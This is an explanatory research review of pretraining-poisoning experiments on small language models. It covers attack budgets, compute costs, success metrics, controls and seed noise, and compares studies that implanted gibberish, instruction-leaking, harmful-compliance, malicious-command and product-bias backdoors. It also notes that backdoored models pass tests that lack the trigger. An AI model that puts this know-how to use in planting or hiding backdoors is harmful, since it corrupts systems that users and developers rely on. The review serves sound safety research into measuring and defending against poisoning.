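# Simulating pretraining poisoning on small models and extrapolating to frontier models

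## What pretraining poisoning is and why it is studied on small models

Pretraining poisoning means planting documents in the text that a language model first learns from, so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. Developers collect much of that text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers want to know how much planted text it takes to change a model's behaviour, and whether the change lasts until the model reaches its users. They have almost no way to test this on the largest models, so they study small ones.

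Developers train a chatbot, or an agent that acts through tools such as a command line, in two stages. During pretraining, the model works through a very large body of text, the corpus, and at each point predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. After each batch of text, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions. The pretrained model can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant. The second stage, post-training, turns it into a useful one. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example conversations. Next comes preference training, for instance direct preference optimization (DPO), which pushes the model towards the better of two answers. Many developers add reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards answers or actions that score well.

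Outsiders can tamper with pretraining data more easily than with post-training data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) note in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that companies curate post-training data heavily and often check it by hand, whereas nobody can read a pretraining corpus of trillions of tokens. Earlier research showed that an outsider could get text into training sets by editing Wikipedia at the right moment. People are now publishing text meant to spoil training data, such as the "Poison Fountain" material that *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examines.

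### Poison documents, triggers and backdoors

A poison document is one that somebody puts into the training text to implant a behaviour in the model. The behaviour is often a backdoor, meaning that it appears only when the input contains a particular piece of text, called the trigger. In the standard laboratory example, a denial-of-service backdoor, the model writes gibberish after the trigger and normal prose otherwise. Zhang and colleagues also tried backdoors that make a model repeat its private instructions or comply with harmful requests. Their fourth attack had no trigger and biased the model towards one product over a rival, or towards a false fact, for every user who asked.

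Backdoors are hard to find because the model behaves normally for a tester who does not know the trigger. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models to run a malicious command in response to a trigger. Their poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs on which the implanted behaviour appears. Persistence is whether the behaviour is still measurable after later clean training or post-training.

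### The usual threat model

A threat model sets out what the attacker can do and what the attacker knows. In Zhang and colleagues' threat model, the attacker can add documents with any content, up to a limit that they mostly set at 0.1% of the corpus. The attacker does not control the order of the training data, so the added documents land at random positions. The attacker also does not know the architecture (the design of the network) or the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), and has no say in post-training. Hu and colleagues kept these assumptions and added further unknowns, including the mixture of clean data and the system prompt of the finished agent.

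In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) changed the attacker's budget to a fixed number of documents, whatever the size of the corpus. Their attacker wants the model to behave normally and remain capable whenever the trigger is absent.

These assumptions determine much of the experiment's design. Because the poison is assumed to land at random positions, the experimenter shuffles it into the corpus. The attacker is also assumed not to know how the model will be post-trained, which matters for poison documents that imitate conversations. Chat models read conversations in a template, a fixed markup that separates the user's turns from the model's. If the experimenter wrote the poison in the template that post-training later uses, the attacker would have knowledge that the threat model rules out, and the result could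 overstate the danger. Zhang and colleagues therefore used the templates of five other models, and Hu and colleagues used 32 templates, none of them their own agent's.

The threat model also explains why these researchers poison the pretraining text. The "sleeper agents" experiments of 2024 implanted backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning a model on large amounts of malicious data. Zhang and colleagues doubt that a real attacker would have access at that stage, and they expect training from scratch to behave differently from fine-tuning a finished model.

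### Poison count and poisoning rate

The amount of poison in a training run can be measured as a count or a rate. The poison count is the number of poison documents the model trains on, and the poisoning rate is poison tokens as a share of all training tokens.

The documents that Souly and colleagues planted averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them total 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens used to train their 600-million-parameter model. Their 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens, so the same 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training data, a rate about 22 times lower.

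If the rate is instead fixed at 0.1%, the 12-billion-token run contains 12 million poison tokens, or roughly 7,000 documents of the same length, and the 260-billion-token run contains about 155,000 such documents. When an experimenter compares model sizes at a fixed rate and increases the data in step with the model, the larger model sees far more poisoned examples. A higher success rate could then come from the model's size or from the extra examples.

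The choice of unit also changes how alarming the threat looks. An attacker needs more text as corpora grow if success depends on the poisoning rate, but not if it depends on the number of poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues argue for the number of documents, since 250 implanted their backdoor at every model size they trained. This unit is imperfect too, because an attacker who was sure of getting one page into a corpus could make the page longer, as Anthropic, one of the organisations behind the study, points out in its summary. It is safest to report documents, tokens and rate together.

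### What a full-scale test would cost

Frontier models, the most capable of their time, are out of reach for this kind of experiment mainly because of the computing they take. A rule of thumb gives the amount:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations in training (floating-point operations, or FLOP), N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. *Estimation*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, explains that passing a token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many, or four.

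How many tokens to use for a given model is a separate choice. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in about equal proportion as the compute budget grows. They tested the prediction with Chinchilla, a model of 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Researchers now call a run at this ratio of 20 tokens per parameter Chinchilla-optimal, and a run far above it over-trained. Substituting D = 20N into C ≈ 6ND gives C ≈ 120N², so at this ratio a model ten times larger takes a hundred times as much compute to train.

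The table applies the rule to the four Chinchilla-optimal sizes that Souly and colleagues trained and to Chinchilla itself. The last column gives the share of each run's training tokens that 420,000 poison tokens would make up.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Poisoning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 5 × 10²⁰ | 0.001% |
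| 7 billion | 140 billion | 6 × 10²¹ | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 2 × 10²² | 0.00016% |
| 70 billion (Chinchilla) | 1.4 trillion | 6 × 10²³ | 0.00003% |

The 13-billion-parameter runs were part of what their authors described as the largest pretraining poisoning experiments to that date. Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, some 25,000 times more than those runs. *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), from the RAND Forecasting Initiative, cited this estimate in September 2025, when it was the largest Epoch AI had published.

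The figure is rough because, as Epoch AI warns, it rests largely on public statements by xAI, which are often vague. It is also ageing, and there appears to be no comparable public estimate for the closed models of 2026. A year later, Epoch AI's overview of its findings still named Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Its list of the largest training runs also gives no number for two earlier models, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so the real gap is probably wider than 25,000.

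A poisoning rate can't be calculated from a compute estimate. The rate depends only on the number of training tokens, while the estimate gives the product of parameters and tokens without showing how the developer divided the total between them. Mixture-of-experts models add a further complication because they send each token through only part of the network, so the rule counts only the parameters in use.

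Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost about $490 million and took 246 million H100 chip-hours. At the same price per operation, training a 13-billion-parameter model would cost around $20,000.

One run would not be enough, because separating the effect of poison from chance and from model size requires varying one thing at a time and repeating the runs. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models in their main experiment. They varied the model size, the amount of clean data and the poison count, and ran each combination with three random seeds, the starting values that determine the random parts of a run. By the 6ND rule, all 72 runs together took about 2.5 × 10²³ operations, one two-thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4. Seventy-two runs at Grok 4's price would cost about $35 billion.

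A developer could avoid most of that cost by planting a harmless backdoor in a large training run it was already paying for. Zhang and colleagues recommend this. The result would be valuable, but it would come from a single run, with no matching unpoisoned model of the same size for comparison, and only a few companies could do it.

### Four affordable designs

Everyone else relies on four cheaper designs, often in combination.

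- Training small models from scratch on poisoned text is the most direct. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, used models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and Hu and colleagues stopped at 4 billion.
- Continued pretraining saves the cost of the early part of a run: the experimenter takes a checkpoint, a saved state of a partly trained model, and resumes next-token training with poison mixed in, as Souly and colleagues did with the 6.9-billion-parameter version of the open model Pythia.
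- Chosen placement gives up the random order on purpose, so that the experimenter can see whether it matters when the poison appears and how densely.
- Partial post-training puts the poisoned model through a shortened version of the later stages, SFT and DPO in the case of Zhang and colleagues, with RL added by Hu and colleagues.

Most of these experiments skip data filtering. Before pretraining, a developer typically removes duplicates, pages in unwanted languages and text that a classifier rates as poor. Experimenters usually add their poison to a corpus that has already been cleaned this way. Their success rates therefore apply only once the poison is in the corpus, and don't measure how likely it is to get there. Graf and colleagues criticise earlier work for this. Their attacker can post on web pages like any other user and try out publicly released filters, but cannot control which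 pages a crawler collects or a developer keeps. They estimate an inclusion probability, the chance that a text placed on the web ends up in the final training corpus. If that probability were one in a thousand, an attacker would need to place about 250,000 poison documents on the web to get 250 into the corpus.

Compared with a frontier run, a small experiment has fewer parameters, fewer tokens, often a different ratio between the two, lighter post-training and no filter that might remove the poison. Published results differ on how model size affects poisoning. Souly and colleagues found that the same number of poisoned documents was enough for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues found that the attack's success rate rose with each increase in size. Graf and colleagues found that SFT on clean data removed proportionally more of the poison's effect from their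 larger models than from their smallest. The three teams implanted different behaviours and measured them differently, so all three could be right about their own runs. Zhang and colleagues call their work an approximation of industrial pretraining, and Anthropic says it is unclear how far the constant document count will hold as models grow. It is therefore an open question which findings from small experiments apply at frontier scale.

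## Choosing a behaviour to implant and a way to measure it

An experimenter first has to decide what the poison should make the model do. This choice determines how long the model must train before the experimenter can tell whether the poison worked, and therefore how much compute each measurement takes.

### Behaviours that show before post-training and behaviours that don't

A base model, which has had no post-training, will often write a harmful answer to a harmful request because it has not yet learned to refuse. Souly and colleagues point out that a backdoor meant to make a model comply with harmful requests therefore can't be tested at this stage, since the base model complies with or without the trigger. The backdoor shows only after safety training, when a successfully poisoned model refuses harmful requests unless the trigger is present. They call complying with harmful requests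 an in-distribution behaviour, meaning that the model would already normally write such answers.

Souly and colleagues chose to implant gibberish and a sudden switch from English to German because they could test for both at any checkpoint and watch the backdoor form. Both behaviours are out-of-distribution, meaning that a base model hardly ever produces them after ordinary English prose. With an in-distribution behaviour, the researchers would have had to finish every run and post-train the model before they could measure the backdoor.

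How much that matters depends on the experiment. Hu and colleagues' figures for their 4-billion-parameter models imply about 1,700 chip-hours for pretraining and 100 for all of post-training. One test at the end of a run therefore adds about 6% to the compute, while post-training and testing 17 checkpoints would double it. Some of the runs that Souly and colleagues resumed from a checkpoint lasted only 100 training steps, and post-training on the scale Hu and colleagues used would have taken more compute than the run itself.

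Even an out-of-distribution behaviour can be hard to see in a base model if the test relies on something the model learns later. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, clean models never produced the malicious command, but poisoned base models produced it much less often than the finished agents did, because the test prompts used a chat template that the base models had not learned. With ordinary-looking file paths as the trigger, SFT on clean data raised the attack's average success rate on the 4-billion-parameter models from 30.2% to 92.0%. Zhang and colleagues, whose poison also imitated conversations, gave only sample outputs for their base models and took measurements only after post-training.

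The easiest behaviours to study are therefore simple ones. Souly and colleagues reviewed the out-of-distribution backdoors in earlier work and judged that all of them merely make the model's output collapse, except for two that insert vulnerabilities into code and change the model's beliefs. They added the switch to German as a harder behaviour, because the model must keep writing sensibly in another language. It is also easy to score, and general capability alone doesn't raise a model's score. They still describe their behaviours as a narrow subset and leave open whether complex behaviours need more poison. The figure of 250 documents comes from work on gibberish output, and I would not expect it to hold unchanged for a backdoor that requires judgement.

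### What the measures record

Perplexity, the usual measure for gibberish, is how badly a language model predicts a piece of text. For a text of n tokens it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log pᵢ )

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token. A perplexity of 100 means that the typical token had a probability of 1%.

The two main studies of gibberish backdoors use perplexity differently. Souly and colleagues had the model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised average perplexity by more than 50. Zhang and colleagues scored each answer with a separate model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and reported the share of answers with a perplexity above 100. The two tests can give different results. Suppose normal answers have a perplexity of 20, and the trigger turns 5% of them into gibberish with a perplexity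 of 1,100. The average rises by 54, which passes the first test, but the second test gives a success rate of only 5%. If the trigger instead raises every answer to 90, the average rises by 70, which also passes the first test, but the second gives 0%.

The choice of rule hardly affects the strongest results, where the average rose by more than 200 or nearly every answer was gibberish. It matters for weak backdoors, which an experimenter sees when looking for the smallest effective dose. Perplexity also misses some failures, such as a model stuck repeating one phrase, because the output is useless but very predictable.

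Measuring an attack success rate requires a detector for the behaviour, and some detectors are more reliable than others. Recognising German is easy. Hu and colleagues searched each answer for the malicious command, then used a language model to check a sample of the matches. The model classified 98.5% of the commands triggered by file paths as runnable as written, and 93.7% of those triggered by the other trigger, a string of rare characters. For harmful compliance, Zhang and colleagues used a safety classifier, a model that can misjudge garbled text.

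Two further measures check that the backdoor is precise. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered outputs in which the behaviour does not appear. Near-trigger accuracy is the same share for inputs containing a similar but wrong trigger. A model that has not learned the backdoor scores 100% on both, so they are informative only when ASR is high. In the German experiments of Souly and colleagues, poisoning left clean accuracy unchanged but lowered near-trigger accuracy somewhat, and further clean training brought it back close to 100%. The model may have learned a loose rule about odd phrases and later narrowed it. Near-trigger accuracy also depends on how similar the wrong triggers are to the real one, and there is no standard for that.

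To test for changed beliefs, Zhang and colleagues gave the model a question about two printer brands, for example, and checked whether it assigned a higher probability to an answer favouring the attacker's brand or to the opposite answer. This method needs no sampling and detects small shifts. But the model might never write either answer in practice, and a tiny preference counts as much as an overwhelming one. A clean model will also favour the attacker's brand in some comparisons, so only the increase over a clean model is informative, which is what they reported.

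They used a graded measure for the backdoor that reveals private instructions: the length of the longest sequence of tokens that appears in the same order in both the instructions and the answer, divided by the length of the instructions. An answer can score above zero just by reusing common words. They also took the highest score among ten answers to each prompt, which raises the score of any model whose answers vary.

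### The arithmetic of Pass@k

Pass@k is the share of test inputs on which the behaviour appears at least once in k sampled answers. If the behaviour has probability p on each sample and the samples are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once is

Pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Chance per sample | Pass@10 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 97% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 27.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.2% |
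| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The same model can thus look nearly safe on one measure (1%) and badly compromised on the other (27.5%). Hu and colleagues use Pass@32 as their main measure because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for an attack that takes over a computer, but for a backdoor that makes the model write gibberish, the rate per answer is closer to what users would experience.

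The formula applies to one prompt at a time. As *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains, the experimenter should calculate the value for each task and then average, because putting the average rate into the formula generally gives a different number. For example, one of the 4-billion-parameter models that Hu and colleagues trained produced the command in 3.96% of samples after the rare-string trigger. If every prompt were equally susceptible, Pass@32 would be about 73%, but it was 20.0%. The backdoor must have worked fairly often on a minority of prompts and almost never on the rest.

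When success rates differ between prompts, the choice of k can even reverse a comparison between two models. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives an example with three programming problems. A model with success chances of 0.1%, 70% and 90% averages 53% on a single attempt, against 13% for a model with chances of 5%, 10% and 25%. With 32 attempts, the formula gives 68% for the first model and 92% for the second. A study that reports results for only one value of k can therefore mislead readers about which of two poisoned models is worse. Hu and colleagues avoid this by also publishing Pass@1.

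There is a further trap in estimating Pass@k from a limited number of samples. If c out of n samples succeed, putting c/n into the formula gives a biased estimate, as simulations in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) show. The unbiased estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. It is the chance that k samples picked at random from the n include at least one success. With 32 samples and k = 32, it reduces to a yes or no for each prompt, so drawing more than 32 would give a steadier figure.

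### Noise from prompts and noise from seeds

Hu and colleagues trained three 4-billion-parameter models with the rare-string trigger at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, identical except for the random seed. After all post-training, the models' Pass@32 averaged 10.5%, ranging from 3.8% to 20.0%. The team then trained one model at each lower poisoning rate. For the 0.1% point on the curve of Pass@32 against poisoning rate, they reused the seed that had given 20.0%.

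| Poisoning rate | Poison documents | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | full amount | 20.0% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% |

Success falls 25-fold from the first row to the second. The fall would have been about fivefold if the authors had reused their weakest seed. The last two rows are in the wrong order, with less poison giving more success, which the authors attribute to having a single seed.

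The usual error bar covers only part of this uncertainty. For a share p measured on n independent prompts, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 1.4% and n = 1,000, that is 0.37 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.7% to 2.1%. The 0.8% result has a standard error of 0.28 points. The two results differ by 0.6 points, with a standard error of about 0.47, so the choice of prompts and random sampling alone could explain the reversal.

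But that calculation estimates only how far 1.4% might move if the same model were tested on another 1,000 prompts, not how a model trained with another seed would score. At the 0.1% rate, the results of the three seeds imply a standard deviation of about 8.5 points between models, compared with a sampling error of about 1 point at their average. Testing on ten times as many prompts would reduce the sampling error but not the variation between models.

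The estimated sampling error may be too small, because 32 answers to one prompt are not 32 independent tests, and prompts on similar topics may succeed or fail together. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas that account for this clustering and recommends comparing two models question by question when both answer the same questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

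It is unclear from ordinary benchmarks how much seed noise to expect. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three 3-billion-parameter models that differed only in seed had benchmark averages within half a point of each other. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large swings on individual benchmarks across eight seeds at 1.3 billion parameters, even with the data order fixed. The fifty runs in *PolyPythias* (2025), on models of up to 410 million parameters, were mostly consistent but included outliers.

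Backdoor results could well be noisier than benchmark results. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that models trained with different seeds come to agree less reliably on infrequent tokens than on frequent ones, and a rare trigger is an extreme case of infrequent text. The choice of poison documents also adds variation. When Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model with a fixed number of poisoned examples in *Pick Your Poison*, success ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which examples they used.

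### When a null result is uninterpretable

If the model was never able to perform the behaviour, a success rate of zero is not evidence about poisoning. Otherwise, it can mean that the poison failed to implant the behaviour or that later training removed it.

Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem with harmful compliance, the only one of their four attacks that did not measurably survive post-training. The trigger still changed the output drastically, but the new output was often incoherent. They copied the design of the OLMo models but trained on only about 5% of the data used for the originals. Their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51% on general benchmarks, compared with 63% for the original. They suggest that their models may not have been capable enough to answer harmful requests coherently, so the result does not establish that safety training would remove the same backdoor from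 a stronger model.

A positive control would separate these explanations. The experimenter could fine-tune a clean copy of the model to perform the behaviour openly, with no trigger, and run the same detector on it. If the copy can't learn the behaviour, or the detector doesn't recognise it, a zero from the poisoned model is uninformative. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* adapts the method of Kaplan (2026), who used known positive controls and fixed in advance how small a difference had to be to count as none.

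Some results of zero are informative. When Hu and colleagues used only 250 poison documents with the file-path trigger, their 4-billion-parameter model never produced the command on any of 995 test prompts, with 32 samples each. Models of that size did produce it with more poison, so lack of ability can't explain the zero. If an event never occurs in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is roughly 3/n, which here is 0.3% at Pass@32. This limit again applies to one trained model, not to the recipe.

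### The minimum controls

An experiment of this kind needs at least four controls.

- **A clean model with the trigger.** An odd string might upset any model, and this control shows whether it does. It should go through the same training as the poisoned model, post-training included.
- **The poisoned model without the trigger.** If the behaviour appears anyway, the poison has damaged the model generally or taught it a habit. The control has to use the same measure as the main result. In the agent experiment, models given a neutral identifier in place of the rare string produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples, but that came to as much as 1.0% at Pass@32. This is not far below the 1.4% from the lowest poisoning rate. That particular model scored 0% without the trigger, so its 1.4% does look like a real effect of the trigger.
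- **Near-miss triggers.** Without them, an experimenter can't tell a backdoor tied to one phrase from a general reaction to strange text.
- **Several seeds, for every condition in the comparison.** Three is common in these studies. With a spread as wide as the one for the rare-string trigger, it would take about 18 to bring the standard error of the average down to 2 percentage points.

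## Training small models from scratch

Training from random weights is the affordable design that comes closest to a real attack, because the poison is scattered among the clean text for the whole of training. It is also the most expensive of these designs, so the experimenter has to decide which model sizes, token budgets and amounts of poison are worth paying for, and those decisions determine which conclusions the results can support.

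### The 72-model experiment

Souly and colleagues trained 72 models across eight combinations of model size and token budget. They trained four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on the Chinchilla-optimal number of tokens, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that number. For each combination, they trained models with 100, 250 and 500 poison documents, using three seeds for each count.

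Every poison document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The random tokens differed between documents, so a model had to learn the general rule that nonsense follows the trigger, rather than memorise a single passage.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, even though these made up a much smaller share of the larger models' training data. It did not work at any size with 100.

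Two other comparisons support this result. The first uses the half and double budgets for the 600-million-parameter model. Its clean text ranged from 6 billion to 24 billion tokens, so the poisoning rate for 250 documents fell from 0.007% to 0.00175%, but the attack still worked. The second uses measurements taken during training. Since the poison is spread evenly, a run that is 40% complete has used about 40% of its poison documents, whatever the model's size. The backdoor appeared at a similar stage of training in all the models, most clearly with 500 documents, although by then the larger models had trained on far more clean text.

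The experiment shows only that the threshold lies somewhere between 100 and 250 documents at each model size. If a 600-million-parameter model needed 110 documents and a 13-billion-parameter model needed 240, the final results would look the same. Clean text at the standard budget grew 22-fold from the smallest model to the largest, so the results rule out a requirement that grows in proportion to it, but not one that grows more slowly, up to about the 0.3 power of the number of training tokens (22^0.3 ≈ 2.5). The measurements during training narrow the range further, though a model halfway through a 500-document run is not equivalent to a finished model that saw 250. Souly and colleagues call the requirement "near-constant", which is about as strong a claim as the evidence allows.

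### What the grid cost

Training a 600-million-parameter model at the standard budget takes about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ operations by the 6ND rule. One run at each of the half, standard and double budgets takes 3.5 times that in total, and nine runs at each budget (three poison counts with three seeds each) take 1.4 × 10²¹. The 2-billion-parameter row is calculated the same way. The two largest sizes each have nine runs at one budget.

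To convert operations to chip-hours, we assume that an H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision and that training achieves 35% of that, the utilisation Zhang and colleagues report for their runs on older A100 chips. One chip-hour then yields about 1.26 × 10¹⁸ operations.

| Parameters | Runs | Operations, all runs | H100-hours | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
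| 600 million | 27 | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 1,100 | 0.5% |
| 2 billion | 27 | 1.5 × 10²² | 12,000 | 6% |
| 7 billion | 9 | 5.3 × 10²² | 42,000 | 21% |
| 13 billion | 9 | 1.8 × 10²³ | 145,000 | 72% |
| Total | 72 | 2.5 × 10²³ | 200,000 | 100% |

The grid would cost about $400,000 at $2 per chip-hour, roughly the price implied by Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The price per operation used earlier would give a lower total, because the Grok 4 estimate assumes more operations per chip-hour.

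We can check the conversion against a published run time. Graf and colleagues trained their 1.3-billion-parameter model on about 52 billion tokens in roughly nine hours on four H100 nodes. They don't state the number of chips per node, but with the usual eight, the run took about 288 chip-hours, compared with the 322 calculated from the assumptions above.

Published compute totals may not be comparable with 6ND estimates. Zhang and colleagues report about 1.75 × 10²³ operations for all their experiments, but the 6ND rule gives only 6.1 × 10²² for the 35 pretrained models they planned to release. Dividing the smaller figure by their 35% utilisation gives almost exactly 1.75 × 10²³, so their total probably counts the operations the chips could have done at full speed. Comparing that total with a 6ND estimate would make their study look nearly three times as large as it was.

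When compute is limited, it makes sense to locate the threshold precisely with small models, then use a few large runs to check whether it changes with model size. The runs at half and double the standard budget are the only ones that vary the amount of clean text at a fixed model size, and they took less than 5% of the compute. Adding the same variations at 13 billion parameters would have raised the total from 200,000 to about 560,000 chip-hours. Testing five more poison counts between 100 and 250, with three seeds each, would take about 500 chip-hours at 600 million parameters but 240,000 at 13 billion.

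### Why everything can't be held fixed

An experimenter who trains larger models on more text can hold either the poison count or the poisoning rate fixed, but not both. Using the same amount of text at every model size avoids that choice, but then larger models get fewer tokens per parameter. The four main studies handled this tradeoff differently.

| Study | Model sizes | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Held fixed across sizes | Changes with size |
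|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 604 million to 7 billion | 100 billion | 166 down to 14 | Tokens, rate and count | Tokens per parameter |
| Souly and colleagues | 600 million to 13 billion | 12 to 260 billion (main series) | 20; also 10 and 40 at the two smaller sizes | Count and tokens per parameter | Rate falls 22-fold |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.6 to 4 billion | 100 billion | 167 down to 25 | Tokens, rate and count | Tokens per parameter |
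| Graf and colleagues | 65 million to 1.3 billion | 2.6 to 52 billion | 40 | Rate and tokens per parameter | Count rises 20-fold |

When every model trains on the same 100 billion tokens, differences between sizes can't come from the amount of poison or clean text. Hu and colleagues' finding that attack success rises with size is therefore good evidence of the effect of model size alone. But developers usually train larger models on more text, and this design gives the largest model the fewest tokens per parameter. Zhang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model received 14 tokens per parameter, fewer than the Chinchilla-optimal 20. They found a clear effect of size only for the backdoor that reveals private instructions, and suggest that incomplete training may have hidden a pattern in the other backdoors.

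This design also can't separate the effect of the amount of poison from that of the poisoning rate. Zhang and colleagues tested four rates for their gibberish backdoor, from 0.1% down to 0.0001%. Every run used 100 billion training tokens, so each rate corresponded to a fixed amount of poison, from 100 million tokens down to 100,000. We therefore can't infer from their results whether an attacker would have to maintain the amount or the rate on a larger corpus.

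Souly and colleagues can separate the number of poisoned documents from the poisoning rate, but in their main series model size and clean text increase together. The constant threshold could then be the result of two opposite effects that cancel, with more clean text diluting the poison and larger models learning from fewer examples. Their smaller runs help separate these effects. The 600-million-parameter model at double budget trained on 24 billion tokens and the 2-billion-parameter model at half budget on 20 billion, so model size differs more than threefold with nearly the same amount of text. The half and double budgets also vary the text fourfold at a fixed model size. The attack succeeded in all of these runs with 250 poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues made neither comparison above 2 billion parameters.

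Graf and colleagues' results show how easily a fixed poisoning rate can mislead when comparing model sizes. They measured how much more often a poisoned model preferred the attacker's brand than a clean model of the same size did. At a rate of 0.001%, before any post-training, the increase was 3.0 percentage points at 65 million parameters and 11.2 at 1.3 billion. The largest model had also seen 20 times as much poison, so its larger increase may not be due to its size. The next table sorts eight of their fifteen results by the number of poison tokens, calculated from their rates and token budgets.

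| Poison tokens | Parameters | Poisoning rate | Increase in preference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 65 million | 0.001% | 3.0 |
| 104,000 | 260 million | 0.001% | 6.5 |
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 |
| 284,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | 11.1 |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 11.2 |
| 600,000 | 150 million | 0.01% | 16.0 |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | 17.6 |

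Most of the apparent effect of model size disappears when models are compared by the number of poison tokens instead of the poisoning rate. With about 270,000 poison tokens, the 65-million and 709-million-parameter models shifted by similar amounts, although the larger model had a tenth of the poisoning rate. They also shifted by similar amounts with about 2.7 million tokens. However, the 1.3-billion-parameter model shifted less with 520,000 tokens than the 150-million-parameter model did with 600,000. Each score averages only 20 test items for each of three brand pairs, so differences of a few points may be noise. The effect also levels off at around 20 points, so the heaviest doses can't be used to compare models. Still, although the study was designed around the poisoning rate, its results support the view that the absolute amount matters more, for a behaviour quite different from gibberish.

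Research on memorisation suggests the opposite. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, with and without a fixed set of inserted texts. It covered all eight combinations, so model size and the amount of clean text varied separately. The insertions included book passages, biographies and benchmark questions, repeated up to 256 times. With the same number of repetitions, the models trained on more text memorised less on nearly all tasks, and the 8-billion-parameter models memorised more than the 1-billion-parameter ones. These are the two effects that might cancel in the poisoning experiment.

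Differences in measurement may explain part of the disagreement. In the gibberish experiment, perplexity rose far above the threshold for success, so clean text could have weakened the backdoor considerably and the attack would still have counted as successful. Wei and colleagues used graded measures, such as how probable the model finds an inserted passage. The type of poisoned material may also matter, because clean text may interfere less with a trigger that never occurs in it than with a biography that resembles many others in the corpus. No experiment has tested these explanations directly. Until one does, an experimenter studying a new behaviour can't assume that the count matters rather than the rate, and should test this by varying the amount of clean text at one model size.

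### Comparing thresholds in tokens

Two studies looked for the smallest amount of poisoned data that makes a model write gibberish. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents (420,000 tokens) were enough, but 100 documents (168,000 tokens) were not. Zhang and colleagues, who used a 100-billion-token corpus, found a clear effect at poisoning rates of 0.001% (1 million tokens) and above, but not at 0.0001% (100,000 tokens).

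The two ranges are compatible, but the second spans a factor of ten, so the agreement is weak evidence. Souly and colleagues tested their models at the end of pretraining, while Zhang and colleagues tested theirs after SFT and DPO, which could have raised the amount of poison needed. The studies also defined gibberish differently.

The results no longer agree when the poison is counted in documents. In Zhang and colleagues' poison, a random 256-byte reply follows the trigger. Standard tokenizers produce at most one token per byte, so a document would have at most about 300 tokens, including the chat markup. One million tokens is then at least 3,300 documents, and the 100,000 tokens that had no clear effect are at least 330, while Souly and colleagues succeeded with 250. Longer documents presumably teach the model more, since each gives it more random tokens to predict after the trigger.

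Token counts also depend on the tokenizer. Souly and colleagues describe documents with 400 to 900 random tokens after up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, which suggests an average of about 800 tokens, but they report an average of 1,680. This is probably because they drew the random tokens from one tokenizer's vocabulary and the model's tokenizer split the resulting text into about twice as many pieces. If so, the same successful dose could be reported as 200,000 or 420,000 tokens.

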